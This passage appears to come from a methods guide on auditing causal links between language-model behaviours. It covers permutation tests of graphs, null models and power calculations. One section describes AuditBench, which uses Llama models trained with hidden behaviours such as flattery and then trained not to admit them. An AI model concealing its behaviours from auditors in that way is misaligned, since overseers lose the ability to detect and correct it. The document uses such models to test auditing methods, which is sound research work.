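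In the running example, the chain W → A → H implies that the correlation between warmth and hedging is the product of the other two correlations, 0.62 × (−0.54) ≈ −0.34, which matches the data. In the cancellation example, the same chain predicts about −0.22, but the recorded correlation is 0, which refutes the chain. The test cannot distinguish the chain from W ← A → H, because both graphs make the same predictions in both examples.

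### Shuffling the labels of a proposed graph

A graph that leaves out some connections implies conditional independences, which the auditor can test. Some tests will fail even for a good graph, so the auditor needs to know how many failures to expect. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, compare the graph with copies of itself in which they shuffle the variables' names:

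1. Count how many of the proposed graph's implied independences fail in the data.
2. Shuffle the names many times and repeat the count for each shuffled graph.
3. Calculate p, the share of shuffled graphs with no more failures than the proposed one.

Eulig and colleagues first check that no more than 5% of the randomly relabelled graphs are equivalent to the proposed one, because otherwise the test has too little power. If p is then above 0.05, the proposed graph is not significantly better than a random relabelling, and they call it falsified.

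W → A → H fails this preliminary check. A third of its relabellings keep agreement in the middle and so imply the same independence, which means p cannot fall below 0.33. When behaviours form a line, the original ordering and its reverse are always equivalent. These two orderings make up 8% of the relabellings with four behaviours and 1.7% with five, so a line needs at least five behaviours to pass the check.

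A graph can pass this check even if it fails many of its independence tests. On data about cars, a graph based on accepted knowledge failed half of its tests but still did significantly better than its relabellings. On the protein data mentioned earlier, the graphs from two discovery algorithms, including NOTEARS, were not significantly better than chance.

The test gives weaker support to a graph from an algorithm such as PC, because the algorithm chooses the graph to fit the same independences that the test checks. Fresh replies would show whether those independences arose by chance, but they could not distinguish between graphs in the same equivalence class, which differ only in the direction of some arrows.

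### Null models

A method may find structure where none exists, so it helps to test it on a system that lacks that structure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests.

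The paper applies the same idea to BERT, an older language model. It uses simple classifiers to separate positive film reviews from negative ones based on the activations in each layer. The classifiers did much better than guessing on the trained model, but they did almost equally well on 100 copies with random weights, with no significant difference at any layer. Their success therefore does not show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, since a random network also preserves some of the information in the words.

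To calculate a p-value, let B be the number of null systems and k the number whose result is at least as strong as the real one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If three of 100 random networks match the trained one, p = (3 + 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.04. p can only be as low as 0.05 if there are at least 19 random networks.

An auditor can build a null by pairing the warmth score of one reply with the agreement score of another reply to the same prompt. Separate replies cannot affect each other, so any arrow the method draws between these scores must come from the prompts or the method itself. This null is better than a model with random weights, which would write gibberish and be too easy a comparison for a study of warmth and agreement. An auditor with black-box access also cannot randomise the weights. However, pairing separate replies does not help rule out a hidden common cause that varies from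 one reply to the next.

In experiments, the auditor can replace "be warmer" with a neutral instruction of the same length. If the method still finds roughly as many arrows, the original arrows are not evidence about warmth.

### Models with planted behaviours

Researchers can create partial ground truth by training a behaviour into a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or deferring to users. They trained in each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations and with documents describing it, then used two kinds of training to stop the model from admitting to it. In 50 test scenarios per model, every version showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama.

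An auditor therefore knows which behaviour each model should show, but not how that behaviour affects the model's other behaviours. If a model trained to flatter also defers more, flattery may cause deference, or the training may have increased both directly.

To test graph recovery, researchers would have to plant the link too. They could train a model on conversations in which a random half of the replies open warmly and only those replies go on to hedge. They could check that the model had learned the link by setting the opening themselves. They could train a second model to open warmly and to hedge as often as the first, but independently. A good method should find the arrow in the first model and not in the second. The models' other links would remain unknown, so researchers could not calculate an F1 score for the whole graph.

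A method that recovers planted links might not recover links that arise in ordinary training. In AuditBench, one tool raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40% to 87% on a group of models trained on documents, but helped much less on models trained on example conversations.

An easier check is to plant an effect in the data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues added artificial effects to their company records and counted how often their test found them. The test needed about 752 occurrences of an action to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and 40 of the 71 actions were rarer than that. An auditor could similarly add a small shift to some agreement scores, which would test the statistics but not the graders or the interventions.

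### False arrows and sample size

Ten behaviours have 90 ordered pairs. If no behaviour affects any other, testing every pair at the 5% level gives 4.5 false arrows on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false arrow is 99%.

Dividing the significance level by the number of tests, as in the leave-one-out example, gives 0.05/90 ≈ 0.00056. This Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any false arrow below 5%, but makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose an intervention raises the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 15%. The number of replies needed in each arm, meaning each experimental condition, is approximately

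n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05²,

where z₁ depends on the significance level and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detection. Without correction, z₁ is 1.96 and n is about 680. With correction, z₁ is 3.45 and n is about 1,600.

The next table assumes that 12 of the 90 effects are real and that each is a rise from 10% to 15%.

| Replies per arm | Significance level | Real effects found (average) | False ones (average) |
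|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 5% | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| 680 | Corrected | 3.1 | 0.04 |
| 1,600 | Corrected | 9.6 | 0.04 |

Without correction, more than a quarter of the reported effects would be false, but correcting without collecting more replies would miss about three-quarters of the real effects.

With one arm for each behaviour and a shared baseline, the larger design needs 11 × 1,600 = 17,600 replies. This is enough to find total effects, but separating direct from indirect effects requires further experiments. The calculation also assumes independent replies. If each arm has its own 80 prompts with 20 replies to each, and replies to the same prompt correlate at 0.1, then 1,600 replies give about as much information as 550 independent ones. Using the same prompts in every arm avoids much of this loss of information, because differences between prompts largely cancel out when the arms are compared.
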